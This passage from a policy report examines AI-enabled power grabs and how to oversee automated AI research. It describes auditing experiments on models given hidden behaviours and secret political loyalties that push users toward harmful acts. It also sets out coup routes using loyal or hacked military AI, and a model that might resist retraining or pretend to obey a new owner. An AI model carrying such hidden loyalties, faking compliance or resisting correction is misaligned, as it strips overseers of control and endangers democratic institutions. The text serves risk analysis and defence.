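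Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing on a larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with the best extra tool, which had another model write a wide range of test prompts.

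Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. The average success rate across all the tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found a similar problem with tools that examine a model's internals. They detected a behaviour much more easily after some kinds of training than others, even when the behaviour was equally strong. An auditor who does well on test models may therefore do worse on one that a real attacker has altered.

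*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes the first test models built to have narrow secret loyalties. Under certain conditions, the models encouraged users with extreme views to take harmful actions that favoured a particular politician, but otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger it and in at most 2.5% of the others.

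The auditors questioned these models without access to their weights or training data. None of their fixed tests exposed the loyalty when they did not know the politician's name, even if they knew what triggered it. The best test worked 17% of the time once they knew the name. An automated auditor could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones until it knew both the politician and the trigger.

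Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning the conversations were in random samples of 100. When an eighth of the training data promoted the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from that part. When about 3% of the data promoted it, one of the three conversations with the highest rating did. These samples are very small, but a developer needs only one suspicious example to start an investigation. Subliminal learning could get around this check, because the harmful data might contain nothing suspicious.

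Testers may be able to detect a model's secret loyalty by asking it the same questions about several people or organizations and comparing the answers. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, from a July 2026 hackathon, describes a small model that denied having any loyalty when asked directly. When given business scenarios that differed only in the company's name, it recommended strict scrutiny for one company and excused the other. This is weak evidence because it comes from a weekend project on one model, but the comparison is simple to repeat.

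### Whether loyalties are easier to stop than other hidden aims

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than aims that emerge by accident in training. It gives five reasons:

- Defenders can try the attacker's methods on their own models and learn what traces they leave.
- An attacker who uses an AI researcher to do the work has to tell it what to do, so defenders can look for suspicious instructions from people.
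- Models from different companies are unlikely to serve the same principal, so they can check each other.
- Catching an attacker makes it much harder for that person to try again.
- The list of likely principals is short: about 25 leading politicians, officials and executives, or up to 2,000 people if it includes every insider with access to training systems.

The list of possible principals is short enough to search systematically. If auditors tested 25 principals under 200 conditions each, with 20 conversations per pair, they would need 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such searches too expensive even for a moderately long list of possibilities. But Anthropic's monitoring figures imply at least 50 million agent transcripts a week, so 100,000 conversations would not by themselves be too many for a frontier developer. Thinking of the right conditions to test is harder.

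Comparing models from different companies works only while several companies have models of similar ability. According to the essay, one company will more likely than not pull ahead, and then nobody else would have an equally capable model to check the leader's.

The other defences are weakest against the people who run the company. A chief executive who can delete chat records or choose the auditors has less to fear from either. Automated monitoring can also have gaps. In October 2026, METR reported that outside researchers had found some in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

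Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining secure training systems, records of where training data came from, audits of finished models, and monitoring of models in use. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that the rules on access to training systems should apply to executives too. If the head of Alder could not change the training data without approval from two engineers outside her control, she would again need the consent of people who could refuse.

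## How control of AI development could become political and military power

Just as executives depend on engineers who can refuse their orders, people who hold or seek political power depend on others who can refuse to cooperate. A coup needs soldiers, a decree needs civil servants to apply it, and even a dictator needs people to work and pay taxes. In a 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could replace these people, so that a small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy.

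Between 1950 and 2010, over 200 coups succeeded, some carried out by only a few battalions. Mature democracies rarely saw even an attempt, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The essay *Liberty by design* adds that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, which limits what a commander can order.

### How AI could replace the people a ruler needs

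A ruler can do without these people only if AI systems do their work and obey orders that people would have refused. Forethought therefore assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and in some scenarios robots that can replace soldiers. It estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of such a system, each working about five times as many hours as a person. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's current compute could run at least millions of expert-level AI researchers, so Forethought's billions depend on many more chips or on AI that needs much less compute per copy.

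The AI's loyalty to a leader could be open. If an army buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first, some of the robots might follow an illegal order. A head of state who is commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to ask for obedience, and in a war few people would want to delay the robots while lawyers argued about it. Robots with a secret loyalty could also follow illegal orders from someone outside the chain of command, if the audits described in the previous section missed it.

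A leader might also gain power without any AI in the army, by being the only person with access to superhuman planning, hacking or weapons design. Within one AI project, this could happen in four steps:

1. The project pulls far ahead of its rivals. This assumes that automated research widens leads faster than copying closes them.
2. The project keeps its most dangerous abilities from the public. This assumes that security matters more to it than sales.
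3. AI replaces most of the staff who would otherwise use the strongest models. This assumes that the remaining research needs few people.
4. An executive or official obtains unrestricted, unmonitored access, perhaps by citing productivity or national security. This assumes that nobody left can refuse.

The earlier steps make the later ones more likely. A project that is far ahead has less need to sell its best model, and one that has replaced its staff has fewer people to object. If each of the four steps had a 50% chance, all four would therefore happen more often than the roughly 6% of the time expected if they were independent. Much depends on the first step, which is also the most uncertain in growth models.

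### Who could seize power, and by which routes

Forethought thinks the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. It describes four routes to a coup that use military AI and a group of more conventional routes.

| Route | Who could use it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI openly obeys one person | Head of state or senior officer | The army relies on autonomous weapons, and their command rules put one person first |
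| Military AI is secretly loyal | Most likely an AI company executive | The loyalty passes from the company's internal models to weapons, and auditors miss it |
| Someone hacks military AI | Anyone with a very large lead in hacking | Many autonomous weapons share the same flaws |
| Someone secretly builds a private force | Head of state, officer or AI company executive | AI automates both weapons design and factories, and nobody notices in time |
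| Conventional coup, or gradual removal of checks | Head of state or officers | AI gives them a large advantage in strategy, persuasion or surveillance |

The last route is to use AI in government administration, which needs no robots. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labour, a leader could investigate every opponent for tax and permit offences while ignoring the same offences by allies. Replacing officials with obedient AI would also remove people who might refuse orders, which matters most in bodies meant to restrain the leader, such as electoral commissions.

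AI could also help coup plotters make success look inevitable so that nobody resists, which is an old technique. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell all these officers at once that the coup has broad support and is already over.

Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" but supports this with scenarios and reasoning about incentives. There is no record of AI-enabled coups from which to estimate a rate. 80,000 Hours reaches similar conclusions, but Hadshar wrote that profile as well, so the agreement adds little evidence. The profile points out that taking over one government would still fall far short of controlling all the important decisions about the future, because no single institution makes them all today.

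### Dependence on one supplier

A company could gain political power without a coup if a country depended on its AI. In Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations*, Ajeya Cotra argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If one company's AI became far better than everyone else's, the police and the army would have to rely on that company. They would be in a very weak position if its AI put the chief executive's orders above theirs.

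In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes a commercial route to power, in which leading AI companies could launch the equivalent of a national strike by denying a country access to critical applications. He presents this as part of a "tail risk", an unlikely but extremely harmful outcome. The shutdown of Anthropic's best models in June 2026 showed how quickly access can end. But customers still had older models and competitors' products, so nobody gained much power over them. Carvalho accepts that this route depends on how hard it is to catch up with the leading companies.

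Carvalho's other argument holds even if many companies sell equally good AI. Governments and the rich have needed a healthy, educated population to work, innovate and fight. If machines did all of this, he argues, elites would lose their reasons to pay for public education or to support people who had lost their jobs. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil money instead of citizens' taxes become less accountable. The comparison assumes that AI replaces most human labour and that voters fail to secure a share of the proceeds while they still have influence.

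In a more extreme case, a company or country might "outgrow the world", as 80,000 Hours puts it, by becoming richer than everyone else combined. Suppose a company starts with 1% of world output, a larger share than any company has now, and grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. It would produce half the world's output after about 20 years and 99% after about 40. If it doubled in size every year, it would reach those shares after about 7 and 14 years. Its monopoly would have to last that long, even though every government would be aware of what was happening.

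However, governments might not be fully aware of how AI companies influence them. 80,000 Hours warns that AI advisers could subtly favour the company that made them, and that AI could tailor lobbying to each member of Congress. It considers this kind of influence the least studied danger and doubts that it would be enough on its own to bring about a power grab or a monopoly. But such influence could weaken resistance from powerful people, most of whom would otherwise have good reason to oppose both.

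Power gained in these ways could last much longer than a dictator's power does now. Strikes would not hurt a ruler whose workforce is automated, and AI systems could keep pursuing a ruler's goals after the ruler's death. A single world power would also have no foreign enemies to fear. Such lasting power assumes that the AI keeps the same goals through many generations of successors, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

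### A state that takes over an automated company

A government could also let a company develop the AI and then take control of the company. Today's staff could resist by resigning, but *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* argues that the more automated a firm is, the easier it may be to seize, openly or by subtler means.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Governments can also pressure a company without owning it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk when the company would not alter its product for the Pentagon, instead of finding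 another supplier. The administration denies that it retaliated unlawfully.

*The US government may find it difficult to seize control* questions whether the AI models that do a company's research would obey the government after a seizure. A company that expected a seizure could train its models to resist one. Officials would then have to check whether the models were following orders or only pretending to. Developers have not solved this problem themselves, and officials would know the models less well than the developers do.

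Readers of the essay replied that officials would instead put pressure on the company's leaders, or shut down its data centres and turn to a more obedient developer. The essay also acknowledges that its argument is weaker if the AI is good at research but easy to retrain for a new goal. Developers routinely retrain their models, which suggests that a government with a few cooperative engineers could do so too. Testing whether a model resists retraining by a new owner would help settle the question. A model that did resist would also be dangerous, because nobody could correct its mistakes.

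### From a research lead to a military one

Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while no one is vastly better than everyone else at thinking and acting. They apply this to companies, branches of government, and states. A country that went through an intelligence explosion first might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace.

The military value of a lead in AI depends on how long the lead lasts as well as how large it is. Suppose country A's AI is three months ahead of country B's, and both countries need two years to turn a design into a working weapon. A then gets each weapon only three months before B, however large the gap in ability, and B has two years to notice A's factories. To gain a larger advantage, A would need AI that also made its factories much faster than B's, or would have to use its three months to cripple B. Cyberattacks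 suit the second strategy because they don't require factories.

B might not wait to find out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world through AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. If every government expects it, none has much to gain from racing for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that governments would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn those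 threats into stable deterrence.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack has plainly begun, while a saboteur has to act before the rival's AI is strong enough to stop it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects that states cannot see each other's progress well enough. METR's work at Anthropic supports this, since even with the company's cooperation METR could only roughly estimate the speed-up. A foreign intelligence service would have less information, and might attack an ordinary project by mistake or miss a dangerous one.

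Sabotage might also achieve little. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, such plans assume that states can monitor for some dangerous level of progress and that stopping a project at that level prevents smarter-than-human AI. A developer with copies of its weights elsewhere could resume work after losing a data centre. Wildeford is sceptical of the whole scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Deterrence would look more credible if governments announced which projects they would not tolerate, and if sabotage could delay a project for longer than its rival needed to catch up.

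The threat of sabotage would not protect citizens from their own government, even if it worked between states. It might leave them worse off, since a government that feared attacks on its data centres would have a strong reason to bring AI companies under military control.

### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to be transformative in the way that electricity and the internet were, which they also call "normal" technologies. They reject the view of AI as a potential superintelligence. A new ability changes the economy only after companies have built products around it, reorganised their work and dealt with regulation. In slides of the same name, based on the essay, Narayanan also points to a big gap between models and products, because testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

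If they are right, the routes to power that need AI throughout the army or the civil service will open slowly. If an army took twenty years to replace its soldiers, legislators would have twenty years to write rules for the replacements. The public would also see at least part of the change, and most of the people whose consent a ruler needs would still be in their jobs.

The reply is that some organisations adopt AI much faster than others. Anthropic handed most of its coding to AI in little more than a year, and a company can use its own model for research without waiting for customers or regulators. War could also push armies to adopt AI faster. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption.

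Slow adoption is therefore a strong objection to the idea of a robot coup soon, but a weak one to the risk of hacking or secret work inside a developer. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) sets out views shared by people who expect slow adoption and people who expect much faster change. It predicts that AI will remain unsuitable until at least 2029 for settings where errors are unacceptable, but still supports preventing recursive self-improvement that nobody monitors. The best evidence on this objection will be how quickly armies and ministries let AI act without a person's approval, which test scores do little to show.

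### Physical limits on weapons and industry

Even a brilliant weapon design provides no military power until the weapon is built. Chan and colleagues note that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress very much, because experiments take time and new materials need new supply chains. Building a private army has always been slow and visible, and a company that bought explosives and machine tools in bulk would attract attention long before it could challenge a national army.

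Forethought argues that AI could run the factories as well as design the weapons, leaving no workers to report what was being made. It cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 with mass production. A company might therefore build an ordinary robot industry, openly and profitably, and convert it to weapons production when a government tried to break up the company. A plotter who only had to stop other forces from intervening would also need far fewer weapons than a country at war.

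A secret build-up would need a very large industrial base that does not yet exist, so it is one of the least convincing routes for now. Physical limits do much less to prevent hacking or political manipulation. Factories that could switch to a new product within weeks, with almost no staff, would be a much stronger warning than falling robot prices, which would not change this judgement on their own.

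### Fast diffusion

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that any lead will last. They expect hostile states to match the best AI within months, because the core techniques for building AI are widely known, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain. The record so far supports them, since the open-weight GLM-5.3 matched the hacking ability of Mythos Preview after five months.

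A lag that stays constant in months can matter more as research speeds up. Cotra argues that if research accelerates enough, a company a few months ahead could develop AI vastly more powerful than its competitors' systems. In the earlier example of two developers, a three-month lead grew to equal about 17 months of progress at the original pace. Chips are also a physical bottleneck, though a less complete one than uranium.

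The spread of AI capabilities to rivals is a good reason to doubt that anyone could use today's AI to dominate others. To learn whether that reason will continue to hold, researchers would have to compare rivals' models with a developer's best internal model and measure the gap in both ability and months. If the gap in ability stayed small while research sped up, the case that a developer could gain a decisive lead would be much weaker.

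### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can use AI too. A company can search its own software for flaws before criminals do, and an auditor or an opposition party can use AI to examine what a government is doing. Kapoor and Narayanan argue for spreading such defences throughout society, so that safety does not depend on keeping AI away from attackers. Chan and colleagues agree that AI could make the world more stable in areas where defence has the advantage, and that attackers and defenders might improve at the same speed in hacking.

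They are less hopeful about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make vaccines and give them to each recipient. Defence also fails if the defenders' tools are a generation out of date or come from the person they are defending against. Cotra warns that society might be "forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

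The balance between attack and defence therefore depends partly on who gets access and when. Project Glasswing gave selected defenders a head start on attackers, but Anthropic's own staff had the model before any of them. Two delays would show whether defence is keeping up: how long independent defenders wait for access after a developer first uses a model internally, and how long it takes to repair a flaw on critical machines after it is found. If research accelerates and either delay stays the same, defenders will face a larger gap in ability with each new model.

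## Disclosure and audits of automated AI research

To measure how long defenders wait for a new model, outsiders need to know when the developer's own staff began using it. Pistillo (2026) points out in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its public release in 2023. None of the main laws on frontier AI clearly requires a company to publish when its staff began using a model. Their disclosure requirements are even weaker on how much of its research a company has handed to AI.

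### Why rules tied to release miss internal models

Product safety law usually applies when a company puts something on the market. That works for a toaster, which can't harm customers before it is sold. A model that only its developer uses never reaches the market, but it may write the training code for every later product. Anthropic has at least one such model, "Model 2", which it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

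Each new version of a product gives regulators a natural time to check it, but staff can retrain an internal model or connect it to other systems at any time. Kwon and Casper argue that a one-off assessment therefore goes out of date faster for internal models than for products.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, would let officials request a company's code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper describe this as a circular problem, because officials need information that only oversight could give them. Other industries avoid this problem because oversight starts earlier. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins.

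### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which also protects whistleblowers, requires large frontier developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies less time to report an incident.

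| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Regular reports | Summaries of risk from internal use | Summaries of risk from internal use | A general safety framework; a detailed report only when a model goes on the market |
| Reporting of incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Throughout a model's life |
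| Changes that need a new assessment | Not defined | Not defined | "Material" changes, as judged by the developer |

Both state laws call for developers to review the risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A company could say that twenty trusted researchers each running a thousand agents is a small trial. Neither state receives the test data behind the summaries or has an independent way to verify them. New York will keep a register of developers, which officials can use to find out whom to ask, but not what models those developers have.

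The summaries also concern catastrophic risk as the law narrowly defines it, so a company could comply fully without revealing that three executives now direct most of its research through AI.

Lawyers disagree about whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which can include a company's own use. It can also apply when people in the EU use a system's output. But it exempts systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service.

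Suppose Alder's Paris office uses an internal agent both to improve the next model and to prepare invoices. Research is then not the agent's sole purpose, so the first exemption does not apply. If the agent only did research, the exemption would depend on whether work on a commercial product counts as "scientific". Kwon and Casper read the exemption narrowly, while Pistillo treats the question as open.

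The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is more explicit about the danger, listing the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. Signatories therefore have to consider it, but the code calls for the most detailed report only when a model goes on the market.

In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues conclude that existing rules either cover internal AI research poorly or don't specify what companies should report.

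### What companies could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper with the same lead author, proposes 14 measures. Five mainly track how capable AI is, how it behaves in tests or how fast it is improving: scores on research tasks, comparisons with human teams, tests for misaligned behaviour, gains in computing efficiency and staff surveys. The other nine give more information about who is in control.

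| Measure | What it would reveal about control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute's share of research spending | Whether chips are replacing staff who could object | Larger training runs also raise it |
| How the company uses its compute | How much AI labour goes to its own research instead of customers | Companies may sort the work differently |
| Number and seniority of researchers | How many people could still refuse or raise an alarm | Headcount may rise until automation is nearly complete |
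| Researchers' use of time | How much time people spend checking AI's work | Time spent is not the same as attention |
| AI's part in major decisions | Whether leaders choose a course or approve what AI suggests | Staff may play down AI's role |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Where a person can still say no | Approval may be a formality |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Whether human checks catch mistakes | People disagree on what counts as a defect in research |
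| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether AI is working against the people in charge | AI may hide its attempts |
| Trials with an AI told to commit sabotage | Whether monitoring would catch it | The trial may be unrealistic |

No single measure is enough to show how far a company has automated its research. Suppose Alder spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on staff and other research costs, so compute's share is 75%. The next year it spends $18 billion on compute and $2 billion on the rest, and the share rises to 90%. Alder may be using agents instead of hiring people, or it may have trained a larger model. If the computing time staff use to run agents has also grown much faster than the time used to serve customers, automation is the likelier explanation.

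The figures would also help settle whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Researchers can't estimate the returns to research effort (r) well without knowing how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. They now have to guess from news reports and counts of published papers.

Most of these measures show automation only after it has happened. They could also miss the most important step. If choosing research directions were the last task that needed people, automating it might barely change the figures while greatly speeding up progress. The companies would collect most of the data themselves, and a company that feared regulation could understate its use of AI.

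The 14 measures also include no record of which people can change a model's weights, training data or instructions, although they do cover what AI systems may do without approval. That record would be the most useful one for addressing the danger of secret loyalties.

### Testing whether people understand the work

Someone who approves an AI's work without understanding it has little real control over it. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has written that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether the people responsible for a piece of research can explain it.

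The researchers looked for signs of the problem in open-source AI projects, whose records are public. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output nearly tripled. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for code with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other code. This suggests that reviewers wrote roughly as many comments as before, spread over almost three times as much code. Comments are only a rough sign of attention, and staff at frontier developers may behave differently.

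In a comprehension audit, outside experts with long-term access to the company pick a finished piece of work, such as a new training method or an experiment and its conclusions. They study it, then give the people responsible for it short notice of a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, much like an oral thesis defence. Staff can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and why it made its main decisions, and must have a good grasp of the results. The auditors don't expect the team to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can do that reliably. No one person has to know everything, as long as someone on the team can answer each important question.

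The team passes, passes with conditions or fails. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the department would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. Staff can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Bodkin and colleagues don't want individuals punished, because people who fear for their jobs would hide what they don't know.

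Auditors would need to check only a sample. If a team would fail on a fraction p of its work, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a quarter of the work is below standard, auditors would have a 99% chance of finding a failure in 17 audits. They would need 90 audits for the same chance if only one piece in twenty is below standard, so they would also have to look for warning signs.

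These audits could slow the loss of internal checks. If a key researcher leaves, the proposal gives colleagues about two months to regain an understanding of an important system before they must stop building on it. A company could not dismiss nearly everyone who understands its training code and carry on as before. The protection is limited because a company can pass with one knowledgeable person per subject. An insider who planted a secret loyalty would also understand how it works, and would only have to deceive the auditors about its purpose.

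No frontier developer has tried the idea. Qualified auditors are few, and most depend on the companies' goodwill for access. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, which would remove one practical obstacle, but neither has agreed to tests of its staff's understanding.

### The companies' own thresholds

Frontier developers have written policies for what to do when a model's ability to do AI research reaches a set threshold. The table shows the main thresholds as of March 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

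| Company | Threshold | What crossing it sets off |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year | No automatic pause; Anthropic sets out the risk in published reports |
| OpenAI, "High" | As much help as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Fully automated AI research, such as a superhuman research agent | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
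| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI progress substantially faster than in the past because of AI | High security, and a safety case before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI that can replace any Google team working on AI, at similar cost | Higher security still, and a safety case |

Anthropic's threshold is the easiest to express as a number, but the acceleration of 2024 showed that progress could come close to the threshold with little automated research. OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns the help researchers receive, so a company could cross it even if a shortage of chips kept overall progress steady.

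A more precise threshold is not always better. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues in 2025 warned that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger people fear. Companies also write their own thresholds, decide when they have crossed them, and can revise them. In 2025, Anthropic also used a lower threshold, for a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, and in November that year it thought its models might be close to reaching it. It updated its threshold again before its August 2026 report.

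### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog review, adds that the company was less sure of this than before, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

METR read a private version of the report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR largely agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, and thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed it.

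In the public version, published in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it considered an overall speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's main indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

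The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, as the wide margin of error in METR's later estimate shows. So "Not yet by a factor of 2" was defensible as a central estimate, but it conveyed more certainty than Anthropic had. A warning threshold is more useful if a company treats it as crossed as soon as it plausibly has been, because waiting for certainty uses up the time the warning was meant to provide.

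METR published its review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it covered. If progress had doubled in speed, Anthropic could have advanced as far in that time as it previously would have in more than seven months.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, an outside assessment of the February report, had already found that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

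The independence of such reviews depends on the contract. Anthropic had the right to block publication of the review of another section of the August report, on misaligned models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that right and adds that Anthropic made no redactions. For the review of automated research, METR was also allowed to tell readers whether its findings depended significantly on anything Anthropic had removed. A company can allow this without revealing trade secrets, and readers learn how much of the argument they are taking on trust.

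### Competitors and confidential reports

Anthropic's reason for most of its redactions from METR's assessment was that the information could speed up other AI developers. This is a good reason to withhold details of training methods or the size of gains from new algorithms. Publishing such details would narrow the leader's advantage but could also speed up the whole industry, so disclosure is a poor remedy for anyone worried about both concentrated power and the pace of AI.

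The argument for secrecy is much weaker for other information. Among their measures, Chan and colleagues rate the use of compute and AI's part in major decisions as highly sensitive, but compute's share of spending as only moderately sensitive, because it reveals no particular technique. The companies already publish figures on how much code AI writes or how much research it does. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI has also argued that the public needs to understand how its most capable systems drive research inside the company. Concern about competitors can justify withholding a training recipe, but it hardly justifies withholding the number of people who can change a model without anyone else's approval.

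Companies could give the most sensitive figures to a regulator in confidence, and the regulator could publish industry-wide figures. But then the regulator could see whether one developer was pulling ahead and the public could not, though this matters most for the concentration of power. Suppose AI leads 20% of the research at each of five developers, and the average then rises to 30%. All five may have moved to 30%, or one may have jumped to 70% while the others stayed at 20%.

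A government with this information would also know which company was most worth pressuring or taking over. In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed powers could let a government slow every developer except one it favours. If developers reported to independent auditors as well as officials, it would be harder for either group to hide what it learned.

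When a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report, the company refused. Lawmakers who want such information will probably need a law that requires companies to provide it.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider placing accredited auditors or supervisors inside the leading developers, as American regulators do at nuclear plants and large banks. METR has acknowledged that it could lose access if it objects to a company's redactions. An auditor whom the company can neither choose nor dismiss would not have that worry.

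## Rules to slow, license or ban self-improving AI

An auditor inside an AI company can report that its research is speeding up, but can't slow that research unless the law gives someone the power to do so. In the second half of 2026, staff at AI companies, the head of Anthropic, members of Congress and a California senator proposed ways to do this. None of the proposals had become law by early December. The proposals differ mainly in what they would restrict: releasing a model, using it for research, spending compute on research, or building certain models at all.

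### Preparation, audits and licences

Employees of frontier developers made the mildest proposal. In "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, they said the world lacked the tools to slow AI development across the leading developers. Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories and notes that they wanted preparation, not an immediate slowdown. The statement forbids nothing, but it shows that many people who see AI research from the inside expect it to accelerate soon.

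The FRONTIER Act would add duties for developers but few prohibitions. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original bill, from July, required independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements that varied by the developer's size. It also set uniform national standards so that rules would not differ from state to state. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill, and her version leaves stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a new regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and independent organisations that would check them. But the bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have few criteria for judging a model.

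Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would again do the checking. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice, which grew out of its June orders. Because the licence would apply only to release, a slow approval would delay customers but not the developer's own researchers.

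### Making developers wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed restricting internal use directly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that developers must slow the growth of AI's capabilities. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them:

- Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally.
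- The government or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- Developers wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
- Developers can't train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

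The wait would apply to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it. During the wait, the developer could not use that model to make future frontier models more capable, but its researchers could keep using older models. The embedded evaluators would be well placed to notice a breach. The plan is an outline with no bill to enact it, but Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment.

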